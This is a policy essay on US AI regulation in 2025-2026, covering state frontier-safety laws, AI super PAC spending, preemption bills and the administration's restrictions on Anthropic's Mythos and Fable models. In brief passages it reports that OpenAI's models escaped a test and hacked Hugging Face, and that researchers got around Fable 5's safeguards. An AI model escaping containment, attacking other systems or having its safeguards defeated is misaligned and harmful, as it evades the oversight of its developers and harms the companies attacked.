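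By August, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 didn't cover the hack, and Wiener called that a mistake. The gap is probably there because SB 53 makes loss of control over a model a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. In this case, the narrowing that helped SB 53 pass seems to have kept the state from getting the kind of evidence the law was supposed to produce.

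The hack also changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, but afterwards it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A year earlier, legislators had been cutting the bill to satisfy companies.

New York's law applies from 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners, renew it at least every two years, and help pay for the office that supervises them. Unlike its California counterpart, that office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, with similar rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override all three laws, and the White House has urged it to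 override state rules on AI.

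## Industry money and the fight over federal preemption in the United States

During the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, investors, technology companies and some members of Congress campaigned against strict AI rules. Leicht warned that this kind of opposition would outlast the bill. By August 2025, part of the opposition had a permanent organisation with about $100 million to spend on elections. Its main goal was a federal law that would preempt, or override, state rules like those California and New York were then preparing.

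Making AI a bigger issue could therefore also lead opponents of AI rules to organise. But the timing of the spending suggests that the industry was responding more to pending bills than to public alarm.

### From lobbyists to super PACs

Companies hired lobbyists well before they spent heavily on elections. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count showing that the number of people lobbying on AI issues in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them. The count is a poor measure of effort, because it may include people who raised AI once in a meeting about taxes as well as people who worked on nothing else.

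The election money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest super PAC network in AI, started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. It backs Democrats through one arm, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, describes the network as modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future and Fairshake share a strategist.

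Leading the Future has announced much larger sums than its main super PAC has reported to the Federal Election Commission. The announced totals appear in an article from Rep. Lieu's office and in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NOTUS, a news site, gives the filed total for 2025, and Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. The June balance comes from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

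| Date | Announced by the network | Filed by the main super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised | $50.3 million raised |
| Spring 2026 | More than $140 million raised | About $75 million raised |
| End of June 2026 | – | $31.5 million left, after $20 million in transfers to its two arms |

The announced totals also cover affiliated groups, including Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. They may include pledges that donors had not yet paid.

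Four people supplied nearly all of the $75 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. A few people with a great deal at stake could therefore organise against AI rules within weeks, whereas supporters of regulation have to turn the mild preferences of millions of voters into pressure on Congress.

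Supporters of stronger safeguards also had wealthy backers. Their network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. By late June 2026, groups described as "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups (Fortune, 2026). Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 to influence state elections.

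Stan reports that AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by the November vote, so the industry was paying for both sides of the argument. In Culpepper's account of quiet politics, strict rules are possible when businesses disagree among themselves, as they clearly did on AI.

### How companies influence policy between elections

Super PACs are the most visible form of influence, but experts interviewed before Leading the Future existed were more worried about other kinds. Wei and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with 17 specialists in AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They also drew up a list of 15 ways in which companies can influence policy. The interviewees most often described these four:

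- setting the agenda, for example by spreading arguments against regulation or steering debate towards some problems and away from others (15 of 17 interviews);
- lobbying and other direct contact with legislators (13);
- influencing academics, whose work then reaches policymakers (10);
- controlling information that the government lacks (9).

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so a company that persuades legislators to fix a badly written clause isn't engaging in capture. Their examples of captured outcomes include underfunded regulators and weak federal rules that override better state ones. Critics say preemption would do roughly the second.

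The interviews are better evidence of how influence works than of how much it achieves. None of the three groups interviewed was from industry, and people asked about capture are likely to report it. The number of interviews that mention lobbying also can't show whether lobbying changed a law. But the agenda-setting result suggests that companies could benefit from public attention if they helped decide which issues it focused on.

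In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) apply Kingdon's framework to generative AI. They argue that ChatGPT's release was a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. They also add a "technology stream" to Kingdon's three. Big companies control much of this stream because they own the digital infrastructure, and in the study's account they also influence the other three, mainly in their own interest.

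This reverses Birkland's expectation that focusing events favour people who want to change policy. The reason may be that ChatGPT's release made OpenAI look indispensable, whereas an air crash makes an airline look careless. Governments that wanted to understand the technology had to talk to the companies building it, and Sunak met three AI chief executives six months after the release.

Still, the study covers one case through one framework and has no comparison to show how powerful the same companies would have become anyway. Greater influence also didn't guarantee that companies would get their way. Despite resistance from companies and three large governments, the European Union adopted stricter duties for the most capable models after ChatGPT's release than its member states had agreed on just before the release.

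### Preemption from 2025 to the summer of 2026

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the Republicans' main budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes its failure to drafting flaws and procedural problems. Cruz's team had to adapt the proposal to the special rules for budget bills, and its vague wording reached further than Cruz publicly claimed.

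Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, so the result greatly overstates the opposition to preemption. That November, with Trump's endorsement, its supporters tried to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill. Sen. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged his colleagues in a letter published by his office to oppose the whole bill if it contained one. He pointed to a bipartisan coalition of governors, attorneys general and state legislators who wanted to keep their powers. He feared losing protections that included children's safety online, rules on deepfakes and action on electricity prices. People could find these arguments persuasive without expecting AGI, and Congress again passed no moratorium.

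On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the White House's science office to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump still needed Congress to pass the legislation.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of their Great American AI Act, which would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. In exchange, developers would accept federal duties. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan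 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million a day, while California's law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

Rep. Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would override a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and said state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new national standards.

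The trade had little support. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that House Democrats' own AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that had run advertisements in Trahan's state, said the draft would turn the floor for state laws into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption clause. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted preemption but looked to a committee chairman, rather than Obernolte, for a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

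The sponsors then took out the parts on frontier models and rewrote them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists the bill's requirements, which depend on a developer's size: model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, argued for the bill by pointing out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that week. The escape fits Kingdon's account, because the sponsors had a worked-out proposal ready when it happened.

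The new bill preempts much less. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it preempts state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, and leaves states free to act on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. That won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

This compromise is more awkward for people worried about AGI than for other supporters of regulation. The state laws it would still displace are those on catastrophic risk, which came closest to addressing loss of control. In exchange, developers would face independent audits, which California and New York both dropped to get their laws signed. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends largely on enforcement, since New York's new office would have broad power to add rules, while a federal standard might take years to update.

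### What happened to the targeted candidates

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The group spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that industry money works. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't choose an opponent of regulation. He was the preferred successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores had more AI money behind him than against him and still lost. But a state legislator considering a similar bill would probably notice the loss, whatever the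 reason for it. Newsday reports that Bores warned the spending would deter other lawmakers.

The November results were worse for Leading the Future. The table combines figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, with figures from Stan and the tracker. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

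| Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate | $4.1–5.2 million for, mostly from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Mike Rogers (Republican), Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for, from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (Republican), Alabama | $960,000 for in the primary, from Public First | Lost |
| Susan Collins (Republican), Maine Senate | $810,000 for, from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
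| Laurie Buckhout (Republican), North Carolina | $509,000 for in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against, from the Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Gabe Evans (Republican), Colorado | $600,000 against, from Public First | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (Republican), Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for in the primary, from Public First | Won |

These results mostly reflect a very good night for Democrats, who won Senate seats even in Kansas and Texas. Republicans lost whether the AI money backing them came from supporters or opponents of regulation. Marques lost despite Public First's help. The group's opposition to Evans looks like a success but may have made no difference.

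Overall win rates are even less informative. White says industry super PACs give fairly small amounts to near-certain winners, which buys goodwill and improves their win records. Public First had backed the winner in 10 of its first 11 races, but we can't tell what its money achieved without knowing how safe those seats were.

### China, innovation, "doomers" and capture

Opponents of AI rules mostly answer warnings by changing the subject. Their arguments about China and innovation are so common that supporters of regulation have adopted them. Scalise, an opponent, said he was "against any form of preventing innovation in America". Supporters of the FRONTIER Act made similar appeals. Obernolte promised that it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and Trahan said it would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". A sponsor who accepts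 those tests has to show that each duty would do little to hold back innovation or competitiveness, which makes it very hard to propose a limit on training or release.

"Doomer", an insult for people who expect AI to end in disaster, attacks the person giving the warning. It works best while the predicted harm is hard to demonstrate.

Some critics of AI regulation call it regulatory capture, arguing that leading AI companies ask for strict rules to keep smaller rivals out. This turns a complaint about corporate power into an argument against regulation. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use the term in this narrow sense. They question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its two founders later provided about two thirds of Leading the Future's disclosed money. Still, a company can benefit from rules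 it already follows, and Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalise existing practice. High revenue thresholds reduce the danger to small firms, but they don't remove the advantage that a company already following the rules has over a large rival with weaker safety procedures.

It is unclear how much any of these arguments sways voters. In the Associated Press poll from October, far more adults thought it very important to keep AI under human control than to compete with China. The two polls on SB 1047 suggest that arguments against regulation can sway voters, since support was far lower in the poll that mentioned the bill's possible costs to business. But the polls also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to the innovation argument. A survey that randomly assigned respondents to receive an argument about China, one about start-ups,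 or no argument would be much better evidence.

The industry's advertisements suggest that campaign professionals didn't expect the case for light regulation to win votes by itself, though two examples prove little. During a televised debate in the New York primary, Think Big ran an advertisement saying that Bores was "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026). In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI but warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The first appealed to distrust of corporations and the second to party loyalty.

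### Bills or public alarm?

When Andreessen and Horowitz made their first donations, on 22 August 2025, the RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision in New York and California's SB 53 was close to a final vote. The Senate had recently rejected a moratorium that would have blocked both. AI was a minor issue for voters, so the timing suggests that the donations were meant to stop state laws rather than to respond to public alarm.

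Leading the Future's choice of target supports the same explanation. Newsday traces the campaign against Bores to anger at his legislation. According to The Verge, Bores had never planned to centre his campaign on AI safety, so the super PAC was punishing him more for his record in office than for his message to voters.

The cryptocurrency industry had also shown that the method could work. According to the article from Rep. Lieu's office, Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, followed. As with AI, few voters cared much about cryptocurrency. Donors who had seen this could reasonably expect a large fund to make members of Congress cautious about AI, even if it never changed many votes.

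The rise in lobbying in 2023 is harder to explain, because public interest, investment and the number of proposed laws all grew in the same months. Attention to AI also helped produce some of the bills that later provoked the donors, including SB 53. Most likely, specialists' concern led to bills and the bills drew industry money, while the wider public played only a small part until later.

Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October 2026, after $50.7 million in the primaries. If voters' alarm had been driving the spending, the industry should have spent more in contested races as hostility to AI grew that year. By 26 October Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into the general election and still had about $34 million available, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).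 The network may simply have been saving money, or avoiding Republicans who were likely to lose. But Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI.

It is also unclear how many bills the opposition has stopped. Pluribus News reports that 9.5 per cent of state bills affecting private companies' development or use of AI passed in 2025, and that growing opposition from technology and venture capital firms made passage harder. But most bills in any legislature fail, so without the rate for earlier years, or for similar bills on other subjects, the figure can't show how much of the failure was due to industry.

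### When the money becomes the issue

Awareness campaigners can argue that organised opposition also helps them, because voters can see the money and resent it. Bores told Sledge that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". One advertisement supporting him used a robotic voice introducing itself as the AI super PAC trying to destroy him. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

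Politicians had spotted this opportunity early. In March 2026 Ocasio-Cortez warned fellow Democrats that AI companies' money would "end up being toxic", in a post carried by the radio station WCBM. By late May, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described five influential progressives who openly challenged data centres and AI-linked donations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

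Leading the Future's spending also drew in money for the other side. Public First exists to counter the group, and WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* describes the attack on Bores as the reason Anthropic-linked groups entered his race. Schattschneider thought the losing side in a private dispute should want a bigger fight, but here Leading the Future started the bigger fight even though it had more to lose from one.

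It is unclear how much this affected ordinary voters. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Cygnal's poll, in which 1 per cent said AI had driven their vote, seems to contradict this, but respondents to the exit polls apparently didn't have to choose between AI and other issues. The exit polls also combined AI with data centres, which voters had just opposed in almost every local ballot contest.

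The backlash probably made AI companies unpopular allies without teaching many people about AGI. An advertisement about billionaires buying a seat in Congress can raise interest in AI regulation even if it doesn't mention loss of control. That interest may help pass a bill on audits and incident reports, but voters who dislike the donors won't necessarily support the much costlier limits that some people worried about AGI want.

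### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027, when they will gain the power to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned inquiries into AI companies, Nvidia and data centres. The Miami Herald reported that House Democrats were also preparing their own AI framework for the new session.

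AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter released by Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" that included independent evaluation of models. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, to stop them advancing "beyond our ability to control them". The letter is direct evidence that a sitting senator was concerned about the stakes of AGI while bargaining over who would set the agenda.

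Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with his own plan. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that it includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee. Schumer led the Senate's work on AI in 2023, much of it in private meetings, which Hickok and Rotenberg consider a serious mistake. Public interest was high that year, but the work produced no general AI law.

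Neither man could pass such a plan alone. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to proceed, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Trump could then veto the bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono hopes the threat of a veto will produce light regulation. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes if every senator voted, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans. It would also take a two-thirds majority in the House.

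Preemption is therefore still possible after the election, but it now requires a deal between the parties. Republicans can no longer attach a moratorium to a budget bill and pass it with their own votes, and Democrats can't get mandatory audits past Trump without offering him something. He has wanted one national rulebook since at least November 2025, and the FRONTIER Act already combines a limited version of it with audits. Democrats may still prefer to leave the state laws in place and wait for the 2028 presidential election.

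## Claude Mythos and the American government's turn in 2026

In June 2026, while Congress argued over preemption, the Trump administration forced two of the most capable AI models on the market offline. This was a sharp change for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting duty on its first day and wanted to block state AI laws. The change came less than ten weeks after Anthropic first told the public what its model Claude Mythos could do to other people's software.

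### Bank meetings and talk of drug approval

Anthropic (2026) unveiled Mythos on 7 April and said the model "could reshape cybersecurity". The company shared it with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could look for flaws in their own software, and did not sell it openly. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

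That April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would let companies release such models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. Such a rule would have gone well beyond the laws in California and New York, which let developers release a model without permission.

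Some of this interest in oversight may have been tactical. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported on 7 May that the orders under discussion could help win votes in Congress for the administration's national AI framework. Members who disliked preemption might accept it more readily if the federal government was visibly acting on safety.

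Mythos fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event rather badly. It had caused no disaster and harmed no town or industry. The public also barely reacted, since Annenberg's respondents had heard no more about AI in the summer than in the winter. But Mythos affected a small group of officials much as an accident might have. Opponents of SB 1047 had been able to call the dangers the bill addressed speculative, whereas Mythos was finding real flaws in software that banks and government agencies used.

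### The order Trump cancelled

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI and crypto czar, had called Trump that morning without other officials knowing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

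Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One of Axios' sources gave a blunter reason, that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order something "doomers wanted". Opponents of AI rules had been making these two arguments to Congress and the public for years, and a handful of conversations brought them to the president in less than a day.

Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licence in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray later made a similar point, writing that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard and that companies which stay out may come under informal pressure.

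Both the industry and Trump's supporters were divided over the order. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), OpenAI reportedly supported it, as did a group in the administration that included Bessent. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had asked for a stricter policy that would make testing of advanced models mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, contrasts the executives' success with the support for regulation among much of Trump's base.

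### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the first. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between them. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to selected partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because the order was otherwise practically the same.

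Most of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian systems and to set up a clearinghouse where companies could voluntarily help find and repair software flaws. The part on AI developers gave officials 60 days to do two things:

- develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model";
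- design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

The 30 days run before the release to those partners, so the order sets no waiting period before a public release. It also imposes no legal duties on developers. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

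The signed order's licensing clause only stops officials from using that one section as authority for licensing, and a later clause leaves the agencies' other legal powers untouched. Sacks overstated this when he praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, as reported in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing scheme lawfully anyway. The Commerce Department invoked an existing statute ten days after the signing.

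### The letter of 12 June

By June Anthropic was also selling Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as the latest Mythos model but had safeguards to stop ordinary users from using the most dangerous abilities. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards, according to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

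Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company's less powerful models were still available.

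The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The bureau also wrote the 2022 chip controls, and in both cases it could act without a vote in Congress.

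According to Mayer Brown, Commerce used these powers in at least three new ways. It had never treated a whole AI model as a controlled item, and Biden's 2025 rule covered only a model's weights. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not one. And it used a provision about specific countries to require a licence for foreigners from every country, including American allies. A bill pending in Congress would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the Bureau lacked that power.

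A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. A judge might well have agreed, but the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the courts may never rule on the question.

It did so in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic said it would:

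- give the government its frontier models before release so that officials could test them for weaknesses;
- assign research teams to work on the government's security concerns;
- work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a failure of safeguards is, and on a shared plan for responding.

The government had used a binding order to get voluntary commitments. Anthropic could break them without breaking the law, but it now knew what the Commerce Department might do in response.

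### Security or leverage?

People who suspected a political motive had plenty of evidence. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Sacks had also accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators.

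Anthropic also found the stated reason unconvincing. It said the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was narrow, and that the same method could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan, couldn't tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop the British from using American models.

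The security explanation is stronger than these complaints suggest. The letter followed a specific warning about one model, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record on the model's abilities gave some factual support for the government's concern about foreign intelligence services. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

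Officials were probably worried about hacking, and their quarrel with Anthropic made them quicker to issue an order. The best evidence is probably that two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. OpenAI received a request instead of an order, but the reason may have been the companies' different answers rather than favouritism. Politico reported that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that it had resisted. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is otherwise scathing about the administration, concedes that another government might have done the same.

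### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to all its customers on 26 June. At the government's request, but without a legal order, it gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a public post. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't think this kind of government access should become the long-term default. The administration cleared the models for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the planned date.

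The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the limited launch that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress later reached the same conclusion, and Axios described a "shadow AI policy" made case by case. The criticism is reasonable, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will hesitate to refuse a request. But two cases in one month do not yet amount to a system, and the restrictions in both ended within three weeks.

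After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, the administration finished its framework at the start of August (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)) and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on accounts from people who attended briefings, that a "covered frontier model" is a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and risks to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the relevant risks. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it under high security and log everyone who used it.

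The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because an open model as good at hacking as Mythos would be much harder to contain than a closed one. But the government's testers had judged that summer that the strongest open model was Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach its developer.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. That makes sense if the danger is a customer misusing the finished product. It would do little about a model that causes trouble inside the company building it, which is one of the main worries of people who fear losing control of AGI.

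According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October, and it was unclear whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments for testing. That matters to Britain, whose institute depends on early access to American models.

### A fear of hackers

A few officials became alarmed in April, and by mid-June the government had imposed one of the most drastic restrictions on an AI model anywhere. This is strong evidence that elite attention can produce binding action quickly, but poor evidence that such action depends on awareness of what is at stake with AGI. Under the executive order, officials are to measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", and the letter's legal grounds concern emerging technology and foreign intelligence services. Neither depends on a belief that AI will match people at most work or escape human control.

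The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to AI security. The service also notes a memorandum of 5 June in which Trump told national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster. He asked that these systems be "steerable, and controllable", which shows some concern about control, but the memorandum's main purpose was to get more AI into use.

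For a rough comparison, OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and hacked another company, which was much closer to a loss of control than anything Mythos or Fable had done. The administration still kept the voluntary approach it had chosen in June. At a White House event on 29 September, technology executives signed an accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order Trump signed that day changed the government's word for AI to "super intelligence". It also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), which could matter if a later law uses it.

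Awareness of AGI may still have played an indirect part. Anthropic's founders have long warned about advanced AI, and a less worried company might have released Mythos without calling it dangerous. Officials would then have learned about its abilities later, perhaps from someone it had been used to harm.

Kingdon's theory explains how quickly the government acted better than any change in beliefs about AGI. Frazier and Ball had already proposed a period for the government to examine a model before release, and the Commerce Department's testing centre already had agreements with the leading developers. The export powers were also already law. Officials had little to invent, and their legal position was weakest where they did have to, in stretching export law to cover remote access.

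### What a statute would add

| Step in 2026 | Legal duty on developers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | None | Until a president revokes it |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | A licence before any foreign national could use two models | 18 days |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None; the government made a request | 12 days |
| Framework for covered frontier models, August | None; participation is voluntary | No known end date |

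The only binding measure imposed on developers applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* observes that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made", and that only Congress can bind the next administration as well as this one.

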